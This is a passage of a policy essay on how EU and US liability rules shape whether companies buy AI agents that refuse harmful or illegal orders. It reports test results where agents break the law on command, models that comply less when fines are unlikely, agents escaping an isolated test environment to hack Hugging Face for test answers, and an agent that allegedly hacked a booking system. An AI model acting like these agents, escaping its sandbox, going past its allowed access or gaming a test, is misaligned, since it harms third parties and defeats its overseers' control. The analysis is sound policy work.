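The bans on sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, come closest to requiring agents that refuse. A developer breaks them if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards, along with filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Developers must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards.

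Deployers break these bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. According to the preamble, they may use a system that lacks the required safeguards as long as their purpose is lawful, and they do not break the bans if it produces the material by accident. The European Union has thus made developers responsible for supplying refusals and left deployers free to buy agents without them.

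That could still work, because buyers' preferences matter much less if no developer may sell an agent that makes these images on request. A developer's breach might also help a victim under the Product Liability Directive, which requires courts to presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement. But the older bans on deception and exploitation have no matching provision about safeguards, so the Act does not require developers to train their agents to refuse fraud.

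### Duties for high-risk uses

The Act's most detailed duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for sensitive purposes listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The alarm company's phone agent is neither. Its agent for logging smoke-detector inspections probably isn't high-risk either, because under the amendments, a system used only for purposes like automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

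A hiring agent is a clearer case. Suppose a manager orders one to reject every applicant over 50. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the duties that will apply from December 2027:

- The deployer must follow the developer's instructions for use. If they forbid filtering by age, the manager's order breaches the AI Act as well as discrimination law. A developer could also use its instructions to forbid deployers from working around refusals.
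- It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This does little good if the overseer is the manager who gave the order.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using it.
- It must report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so age discrimination could qualify.
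- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. (Their use as evidence is a separate subject.)

The duties to suspend and report make it more expensive to use an agent that obeys harmful orders. If a company discovers that its hiring agent has been following a manager's order to reject older applicants, it may have to report itself and recruit without the agent until someone fixes the problem. The company would have avoided both if the agent had refused. But the manager who gave the order is not willing to report the harm, so these duties depend on someone else noticing and reporting it.

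### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for a developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A business that buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to screen job applicants would be changing the system's purpose in this way. It would then have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, documentation and accuracy. These rules start on the same postponed dates as Article 26.

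The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by supplying documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A tendency to obey discriminatory orders would seem to be a failure mode worth disclosing. The developer does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore have a provider's duties but little information about what its agent will refuse, which is a reason to buy from a developer that permits high-risk uses or publishes its refusal tests.

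Training the refusals out of a hiring agent could be a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. The term covers changes that the developer did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Removing refusals would affect compliance if the developer relied on them to meet those requirements. The Product Liability Directive applies a similar test to products in general, but the AI Act's test matters only for high-risk systems, so a company that removes the refusals from an ordinary customer-service agent remains a deployer under the Act.

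### How large the fines are

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (EduVerse, *Remedies and penalties*). For breaching deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 50, it is €15 million or 3% (SpringLex, *Article 99 Penalties*), and for giving an authority misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

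The lower limit makes a large difference in the worked example. A deployer that earned $5,000 from each harmful task was about $295,000 worse off with the conscientious agent. Suppose a euro is worth a dollar and the agent's refusals would remove any risk of a fine. A large company facing a €10 million fine would switch to the conscientious agent if it saw more than a 3% chance of having to pay. A small company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000 under Article 5, so it would not switch even if it were sure to be fined. Small companies are also the most likely to be unable to pay damages.

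*EU AI Act penalties* lists nine factors that authorities consider when they set a fine, including whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what precautions the company had taken, and what it did to reduce the harm to victims. A deployer that chose its agent because it refuses harmful work could present that choice as a precaution, which would help most if the agent later did something nobody had ordered.

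Fines, like fraud damages, should create demand for conscientious agents mainly where a company's leaders do not trust its managers, or where an agent might choose harmful means on its own.

### Enforcement and private claims

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that in practice a member state can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority, and according to the amending regulation, this has taken longer than planned.

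The Act also divides responsibility for supervision. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises most systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. National authorities supervise businesses that only use such a system. If the alarm company used such an agent, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the company. The national authority could ask the AI Office to investigate the developer, but might wait four months to hear whether the Office would do so.

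A person harmed by a breach of the Act can complain to an authority, but the Act gives nobody a right to damages. The EU's data protection law (the GDPR) does, so a victim whose personal data a deployer misused may have a claim under it. For other breaches, victims have to rely on national law, and courts have not yet settled how much a breach of the Act counts in those claims.

In an ordinary negligence case, a claimant could argue that a deployer was careless because it ignored its duty to monitor an agent. German law also requires a company that culpably breaks a law meant to protect particular people to compensate them, even for purely financial loss. If German courts treat Article 5 as a law of this kind, the alarm customer could sue over purely financial loss, which she cannot do under the Product Liability Directive. She would still have to show that her harm was significant.

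Consumer organisations may be better placed to act on small losses. A provision in force since 27 July 2026 adds the AI Act to the EU laws that approved organisations can enforce on behalf of many consumers at once. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice and, where the law gives the consumers a remedy, to order compensation. One case on behalf of 10,000 alarm customers could raise the company's effective liability share far more than lawsuits from the few customers who would sue by themselves.

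### Whether a deployer can instruct an agent to obey the law

A deployer worried about these rules might tell its agent to follow EU law. The Aithos Foundation, which researches AI decision-making, has tested how well that works. Its LARA platform (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) places an agent in a simulated business where it can send emails, edit customer records, browse the web and make phone calls. The agent receives an instruction that might normally be harmless but would be illegal to carry out in this situation. It passes if it refuses the illegal act. A panel of AI judges reads the whole transcript and decides whether the agent broke the law, not whether it behaved ethically.

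Each of the ten scenarios concerns a provision of the AI Act or the GDPR. A telecom agent handling a routine upgrade has instructions to collect details of the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. A customer-service agent with orders to sell a premium package gets the chance to exploit an elderly person's confusion about a routine notification. In another scenario, an executive's assistant has to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. (For that one, Article 50 places the main duty on the developer, which must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI.)

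Aithos published its first results in May 2026, covering 12 models and more than 3,000 runs. Lawyers and other outside experts spent over 50 hours checking the judges' work, according to CX Today's *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios*. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* reports that the most compliant model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the law in 46% of its runs. Aithos later extended the test to 18 models, whose compliance ranged from 14% to 56%.

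Nobody had told these agents to follow EU law, so Aithos ran the scenarios again with much stronger instructions (*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, 2026). In the system prompt, Aithos named the jurisdiction and told the agent to obey EU law and its developer's usage policy. It also included the relevant statutory text and worked examples of breaches, including the situations in the test. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached nearly 70%, but no open-weight model (one that anybody can download) got above 39%.

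A second study compared the agents' behaviour in the original runs with their developers' usage policies. No policy clearly allowed what any scenario involved. Claude Opus 4.8 broke its developer's policy in 2% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 79%, and 9 of the 16 models did so in most runs. These figures are less reliable than the legal ones because the policies are often vague and no lawyer corrected the AI judges. Policies also differ between developers, so the percentages do not measure models from different developers against a common standard.

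Most of the policies are rules for customers. Aithos regards only two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as real commitments about how the model itself will behave, and those companies' models broke their developers' rules least often. That fits the idea that developers can train dependable refusals when they decide to, though two companies are not much evidence.

A reader objected that the title and summary were misleading, because the title suggests that agents break the law unprompted, but in most scenarios the deployer orders the illegal act while also telling the agent to obey the law. Another reader replied that such conflicts are realistic, since a legal department might write the standing instructions and a marketing department might then ask for something illegal. This reader added that an agent with enough information about the law should object. The first reader agreed that such conflicts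 were realistic but still found the presentation misleading. The discussion settled on the narrower conclusion that agents ignore instructions to obey the law when later instructions conflict with them.

The objection is right about what LARA measures, since Aithos itself describes the platform as a setting in which the agent must break the law to achieve its assigned goals. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents choose illegal means when lawful ones would work. But LARA is a suitable test for a buyer whose head office forbids fraud and worries that its managers will order it anyway, because the contradictory instructions in the test closely match that situation.

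### Choosing an agent by how it refuses

Detailed legal instructions raised average compliance by 13 percentage points. With those instructions, the best model still scored about 31 points higher than the best open-weight model. A deployer that wants its agent to obey the law therefore has good reason to write careful instructions and to compare how models refuse before it buys one.

As a rough estimate from the worked example, each refusal saves the deployer $1,000 when a harmful task earns $500 and L is 3%. If its 100 harmful tasks were like LARA's, better instructions would stop 13 more of them and save $13,000. Replacing an agent that refuses 39% of them with one that refuses 70% would stop 31 more and save $31,000. But if each harmful task earned $5,000, each refusal would cost the deployer $3,500, and the same replacement would cost it about $108,000. That deployer could use published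 LARA scores to find the agent least likely to refuse.

These sums leave out false refusals. LARA cannot detect them because refusing is always correct in its scenarios, so an agent that refused every request would score 100%. Aithos also did not test other controls, such as a second AI system that screens the agent's actions or a person who approves them. A deployer could buy an agent that complies with harmful requests and use a good separate filter to block the harmful actions.

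Weak enforcement makes refusals less valuable to the deployer and may also change how some agents behave. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), each of 12 models acted as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company and had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with a particular environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the prompt stated that regulation required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of cases.

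The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, equal to the saving from buying the cheapest cartridges. The expected fine was therefore smaller than the saving. Seven models complied less often, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%, while the other five did not change. A deployer that chose one of the seven might find that it obeys the AI Act only as far as the Act is enforced. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that "model selection is itself a governance decision". The exact rates may not carry over to other agents, because ten of the twelve models were open-weight and the task was a single purchase.

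The AI Act's duties on deployers do not mention refusals, and an authority cannot fine a company merely for choosing an agent that never refuses. Even after December 2027, a business could meet Article 26 with such an agent, provided it follows the instructions for use and supervises the agent properly. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and it could use them to advise deployers to check how an agent responds to unlawful orders before buying it. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but they would make it harder for a deployer to argue that it had no reason to check.

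## US state laws and federal bills that divide the loss

The United States has no general federal law on how developers and deployers share the loss when an agent harms somebody. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specific to AI. For most other harms, an injured person must rely on state tort law.

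The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI will be safest if its creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubt that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents define who pays or how careful a company has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. A deployer can therefore only guess at L, the share of the harm it will have to pay for.

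### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. A follow-up investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

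The intrusion added urgency to work already under way in Congress. Days after OpenAI's report, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. Their draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). In September, two other representatives proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards for securing agents (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). These two bills cover control and security, not compensation; bills about who pays followed in October. A claimant could still cite the standards as evidence of what a careful deployer should have done.

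The Hugging Face case is an awkward model for a law about deployers because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. Nobody ordered the break-in, and the victim was another company. Legislators responding to it have mostly focused on agents that act against everyone's wishes. Several of the bills do not address businesses that tell their agents to lie to customers.

### Acts that leave nobody liable

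Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc notes that the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

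The gap is narrower in civil cases, where a victim can also sue for negligence. But that claim fails if both companies took reasonable care, or if the victim cannot prove that they didn't. Axios reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. If the man had no reason to expect this and the developer had taken sensible precautions, the person who was removed might have no claim against anybody. L would then be zero, and the user would have no financial reason to prefer an agent that refuses to hack.

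Courts could close the gap by imposing strict liability, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios they are unlikely to do so under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Closing the gap would probably take legislation.

When a deployer orders its agent to lie, the customer can sue the deployer for fraud, so Weil's gap does not arise. Measures that fill the gap therefore help mainly with agents that choose harmful means on their own.

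### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies equally to developers and deployers. It would also bar the argument Air Canada tried in *Moffatt*, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

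AB 316 does not create new liability. The customer must still prove fraud, negligence or a defective product, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. If the alarm company sets a target of 3% cancellations and the agent invents the fee, the company cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted autonomously. It can still argue that it chose and supervised the agent carefully and could not have foreseen the lie.

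AB 316 probably has a small effect on which agent a company buys. In the worked example, 12% of harms lead to a successful claim and L is 3%. If losing this defence raised the success rate to 15%, L would rise to 3.75%, well below the 10.4% needed to change that choice when each harmful task earns $5,000. The actual increase may be smaller, because the defence already had a poor record. The law does more to stop future courts from accepting the defence as agents become more autonomous.

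### Bills that make the developer pay

Rhode Island legislators proposed a bill in 2025, S 358, that would nearly fill the gap Weil describes. It would make a developer strictly liable to people who did not use its AI system if the system did something that would be a tort or a crime for a human, but only if neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would not be liable under the bill for the lie that the alarm company's manager ordered, so the customer would still have to sue the company for fraud.

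This design barely weakens deployers' existing incentives, because a deployer that could not have foreseen the harm would rarely be liable for negligence anyway. It could also encourage developers to disclose their agents' flaws. If a developer discloses that its agent sometimes lies to meet sales targets, deployers can foresee the lies and the developer is no longer strictly liable for them. The disclosure would shift the loss to deployers, but they would also know which agent to avoid. The developer might still be liable for negligence if it knew about the problem and could easily have fixed it.

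The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would similarly make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the publication Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft would probably do little about fraud that a deployer ordered, because an ordered action is hard to describe as unintended.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would give developers a strong reason to train agents not to choose harmful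 means. Its effect on harm that a deployer orders depends on whether the deployer's intent would release the developer from liability. If it would not, the alarm customer could sue the alarm company for fraud or sue a developer without having to prove fault. Many customers would sue the developer because it is easier, and the alarm company that gave the order might then pay less than it does now.

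The Future of Life Institute published two model bills in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. One, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers only catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. It also covers only the largest general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the models cause. Deployers and end users would be exempt, and any contract requiring them to indemnify the developer would be void.

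Victims of such a disaster would not need to prove a defect, and the developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model "acted on its own". The institute's main example is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, so the rule seems to apply even when a user intended the harm. The bill leaves in place existing claims and criminal law against a user or deployer who intended the harm.

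A developer that releases a model for anyone to download would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. This partly closes a loophole that would let deployers download a model and remove its refusals while the original developer had no stake in the result. People are known to remove refusals from downloadable models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this.

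### What exempting deployers costs

The main argument for exempting deployers is that many of them are small and can do little about the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix a model. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises a similar concern about making users bear all these risks, because some users are individuals and small businesses with little or no technical expertise. Pearson (2026), a student comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes protecting end users from negligence claims altogether because AI models are complex and change quickly.

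A company that cannot fix an agent can still choose which one to buy. Exempting the company from liability removes its direct reason to pay for an agent that refuses harmful work. The exemption protects careful small firms, but it also protects companies that set aggressive targets and would rather not know how their agents meet them.

Developer liability can replace the lost incentive only by changing what agents cost or which agents are on sale. If every customer is charged the same price, harmless companies in the worked example would pay the surcharge and keep the compliant agent unless more than about 2.5% of that agent's customers were harmful.

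Developers could improve on this by charging different prices for different uses. If 10% of the companies using an agent for customer-retention calls were harmful, a surcharge on that use alone would be about 60 cents a task, and harmless companies would save money by switching to an agent that refuses to lie. But the developer has to know what its customers do with the agent, which is easier when the developer hosts the agent than when customers run it themselves.

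Banning indemnities makes the price signal weaker still. An indemnity can send the loss back to the particular deployer whose use led to the claim, whereas a surcharge spreads it over every customer. Developers can also abuse indemnities to make small firms pay for defects they could not have found, which is why the institute wants to void them. A narrower ban could stop developers from passing on the cost of their own defects but let them recover damages from a deployer that ordered the harm. (How companies use indemnities in practice is a later subject.)

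Exempting deployers from liability has little downside for catastrophes that no deployer wants, because deployers don't need a financial reason to avoid buying an agent that might cause one. The downside is much larger for everyday fraud, where the deployer gains from the harm. Rhode Island's bill is better than a blanket exemption because it makes the developer pay only for harm that the deployer neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen.

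### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026, after a Senate hearing on "rogue" agents. The bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

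The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against either.

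The different tests affect what deployers buy. A deployer would take a serious risk by using an agent after reading test results showing that it hacks into other companies' systems, but a deployer that never looked could say it did not know. The rule would create demand for conscientious agents among companies that investigate before buying, and would give others a reason not to investigate. Applying the "should have known" test to deployers as well would remove that reason, though it would also expose to liability small firms that lack the expertise to judge an agent.

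Criminal penalties can deter deployers that civil liability does not. A deployer with $100,000 in assets has little to lose from a second large judgment, but its owner still has a great deal to lose from a prison sentence, which insurance and indemnities cannot shift to anyone else. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail if their products cause damage.

The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the invented cancellation fee or to false smoke-detector records that a company's agent writes in the company's own files. It would apply to the agent in the Australian fitness-class case if the same thing happened in the United States and the user or developer met the relevant test.

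### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, *S. 2937* (2025), divides liability in the most detail. Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, well before the Hugging Face intrusion, and it has not become law.

The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, which would remove a large obstacle for the alarm customer. She generally cannot recover a purely financial loss from the developer under American or European product liability law. Under the bill, she could sue the developer for careless design or inadequate warnings, or bring a strict liability claim if the agent was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. The manager's order would probably count as foreseeable misuse, as it would under existing law.

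A design claim would usually require proof of a reasonable alternative design, as under the Restatement, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The definition of design includes training data, fine-tuning and unexpected behaviours in the product, so a developer would find it harder to argue that a failure to refuse was not a design choice.

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the agent, or if it causes the harm by intentionally misusing the agent contrary to its intended use. Owning or using the agent is not enough. A court must dismiss a deployer that did neither if the developer is also a defendant, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay the likely judgment. But if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed.

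| What happened | Who can be liable under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|
| Manager orders the agent to lie, contrary to its intended use | Deployer, and developer if its own design or warnings were at fault |
| Manager sets a target, agent lies, developer can pay | Developer, if the agent was defective or it was careless |
| Manager sets a target, agent lies, developer is bankrupt or out of reach | Deployer, in the developer's place |
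| Deployer trains out the refusals without the developer authorising or anticipating it | Deployer |

The rule for harm that a deployer orders puts the loss on the right company. Individuals could sue as a group and recover their lawyers' fees, so more customers with small losses might get compensation. If the share of harms leading to a successful claim rose from 12% to 20%, a deployer that paid each award in full would expect to pay $10,000 for a harmful task that earns $5,000.

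That depends on how courts divide the award when the developer is also at fault. The bill makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which is puzzling because joint and several liability normally means that each owes the full amount. If courts limited each company to its own portion, the deployer's incentive could fall a lot. At the original 12% success rate, the deployer earning $5,000 from each harmful task would have to bear about 86% of each award before the conscientious agent became the better choice financially, assuming the developer does not pass its own portion on to the deployer. If a jury blamed the two companies equally, the deployer would be better off with the compliant agent.

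When the manager only sets a target, a deployer that buys from a solvent developer can get out of the lawsuit without showing that it chose or supervised the agent carefully, so its direct L under the bill is zero. The customer could still sue the deployer for negligence under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict, but she might not bother if she can recover from the developer. The bill therefore widens the existing difference in L between ordering a lie and setting a target that leads to one.

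The rule about developers that cannot pay partly makes up for this. A deployer that used such a developer's agent to get around developer liability would take on the liability itself, which could cancel the savings from buying a cheap agent. Companies would have a reason to buy from developers that can pay, and those developers would have a reason to train their agents to refuse harmful work. Foreign developers would also have to appoint somebody in the United States to accept legal papers before they could deploy their systems there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill.

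This works only if developers that can pay damages expect victims to win. Otherwise, a large developer could sell a compliant agent and offer deployers an easy way to escape lawsuits, and deployers might prefer that agent to a conscientious one from a small startup.

Developers can also influence who pays by how they describe an agent's intended use. A use that the developer intended is neither misuse nor a substantial modification. If the developer clearly excludes deception from the intended uses, a deployer that orders the agent to lie is misusing it. If the developer instead advertises that the agent carries out any instruction, the deployer could argue that the lie was an intended use. The developer would then bear more of the loss, so a deployer that wanted a compliant agent would have reason to look for such advertising. The developer could not avoid this with a contract term that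 unreasonably limits its liability, because the bill makes such terms unenforceable.

Under the bill, training the refusals out of an agent would count as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. As under the EU Product Liability Directive, a deployer might argue that developers anticipate such changes. But a modification that only reduces risk is never substantial, so a company could add its own refusals without becoming liable as a developer.

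The Future of Life Institute (2026) also published a model product liability bill under which developers, distributors and deployers can all be liable, with each company's share depending on its actual contribution to the harm. Under this test, a deployer that ordered fraud should bear most of the loss, while one that bought a defective agent and used it carefully should bear little. The bill would also void contracts that transfer a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly says in Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Choosing an agent because it never refuses seems to be such a choice.

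### Conditional protection for developers

Some legislators want to limit developers' liability in return for better conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls this kind of conditional immunity a "carrot" that developers earn through measures such as audits and disclosure.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would protect developers from civil claims over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model's abilities, limits and intended behaviour. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News, and the professional would remain responsible for using the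 tool properly.

For a law firm or medical practice, this could strengthen the case for a conscientious agent. In the worked example, removing the developer's half of each award would double L from 3% to 6%, even with insurance covering half of what the professional owes. An L of 6% is more than enough if a harmful task earns $500, but still too little if it earns $5,000. The required disclosures would also help professionals compare agents before buying. De Chiara and colleagues found that making the user liable works well when users can see how reliable a system is, and the RISE Act combines user liability with published information about the system.

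A published description of intended behaviour is weaker evidence than a test. A developer might accurately state that its agent should refuse to fabricate evidence without showing how often it refuses. Buyers would learn much more if developers disclosed refusal rates and false refusals. The client also has one fewer party to sue, which matters if the professional has too little insurance or none.

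Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophes if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety and transparency reports. The threshold for a catastrophe is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute proposes almost the opposite, strict liability for developers, at a similar threshold.

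Protecting the developer from liability shifts loss to the deployer only to the extent that the deployer can pay. Few deployers could pay $1 billion, so victims would probably bear most of the loss from a disaster of this size. A deployer with $10 million in assets would go bankrupt whether or not the developer was also liable, so this protection would hardly change the deployer's reason to choose a safer agent. The developer would lose much of its financial reason to go beyond what the required reports cover. Protection for developers therefore makes more sense where the remaining defendant can pay, as with an insured professional, than for catastrophes.

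(Defences that reward deployers for taking care raise separate issues, which the next section covers.)

### Federal preemption

Congress could override a state law, which lawyers call preemption. In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House called for one national AI standard that would still let states enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety, according to The Fulcrum. It also proposed that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

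That seems to conflict with Bessent's later statement that creators should be liable for what they build. The two positions are compatible if developers pay when an agent acts against its instructions and deployers pay when they order the harm. Deployers would then still have a reason not to order fraud, but if a deployer could not pay, the victim would have nobody else to sue. Developers would have no direct financial reason to train agents to refuse harmful orders, so they would do it only if their customers wanted it.

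Federal proposals differ in how much state law they would override. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI rules but let states pass stronger protections, and its general savings clause may leave many ordinary state laws in place (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate negotiators discussed in September would have overridden state AI laws and combined a duty of care for AI companies with powers to block unsafe models.

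A June House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would ban state laws about AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). State laws on the use or deployment of AI would remain, Mollenkamp reports. If the ban covered liability rules, it could block Rhode Island's bill while leaving states free to raise deployers' liability. California's AB 316 might still apply to companies that use agents but not to those that develop them.

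The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum and let states adopt stricter rules. Transformer reported in December that the three main federal proposals to regulate advanced AI, including the SAFE AI Act, would also leave stronger state laws in place. None of these proposals has passed. State liability rules therefore still apply, but a company choosing an agent for the next several years cannot be sure that those rules will last.

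## Rules that reward or require agents that refuse

When a deployer has to pay damages, a conscientious agent saves it money on each harmful task the agent refuses, but the deployer still pays for the harmful tasks that slip through. A legal defence can help with those too, by removing or reducing liability for a deployer that took suitable precautions. If buying a conscientious agent counts as a precaution, the purchase can pay off even when the agent fails. (The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 would offer this kind of protection to developers.)

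A defence matters most when a single proven offence leads to a large fine. In the worked example, a harmful company's compliant agent completes 100 harmful tasks and a conscientious agent completes 20. Suppose each completed harm has a 12% chance of being discovered, and the company pays one fine if any of them is. The company will almost certainly pay if it uses the compliant agent, but it still has a 92% chance of paying if it uses the conscientious one, so refusing 80 tasks hardly reduces its risk. If using the conscientious agent also gives the company a defence, the company avoids the whole fine.

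Defences against damages make a smaller difference. A deployer with a complete defence avoids the expected compensation, L H, on every harmful task, whether or not its agent refused. It gives up the profit G only on the share r that the agent refuses. The conscientious agent then pays off when

q (L H − r G) > (1 − q) f c + k

This multiplies the original formula's minimum L by r. If an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks, the minimum L at which it pays off falls from 10.4% to 8.3% when each harmful task earns $5,000, and from 1.4% to 1.1% when each earns $500.

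### Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, applies to both developers and deployers. Among other things, it bans deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. These bans could cover a manager who orders a hiring agent to reject every applicant over 50, but they do not cover lying to customers about a cancellation fee.

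Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, and the company first gets 60 days to fix the violation. If it does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

In Texas, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, or by following state agencies' guidelines. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, calls this defence "self-discovery". Following a recognised risk framework is not a defence by itself, but a company that relies on an internal review must also comply substantially with one, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other three routes do not require this.

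A company could not satisfy this defence just by running a conscientious agent. If the agent refuses the manager's order, the company may have no violation to defend, but if it obeys, the company has to show how it discovered the violation. Regular tests of whether the agent carries out discriminatory orders would help, but a company can test a compliant agent just as easily, so the defence gives companies more reason to test their agents than to choose conscientious ones.

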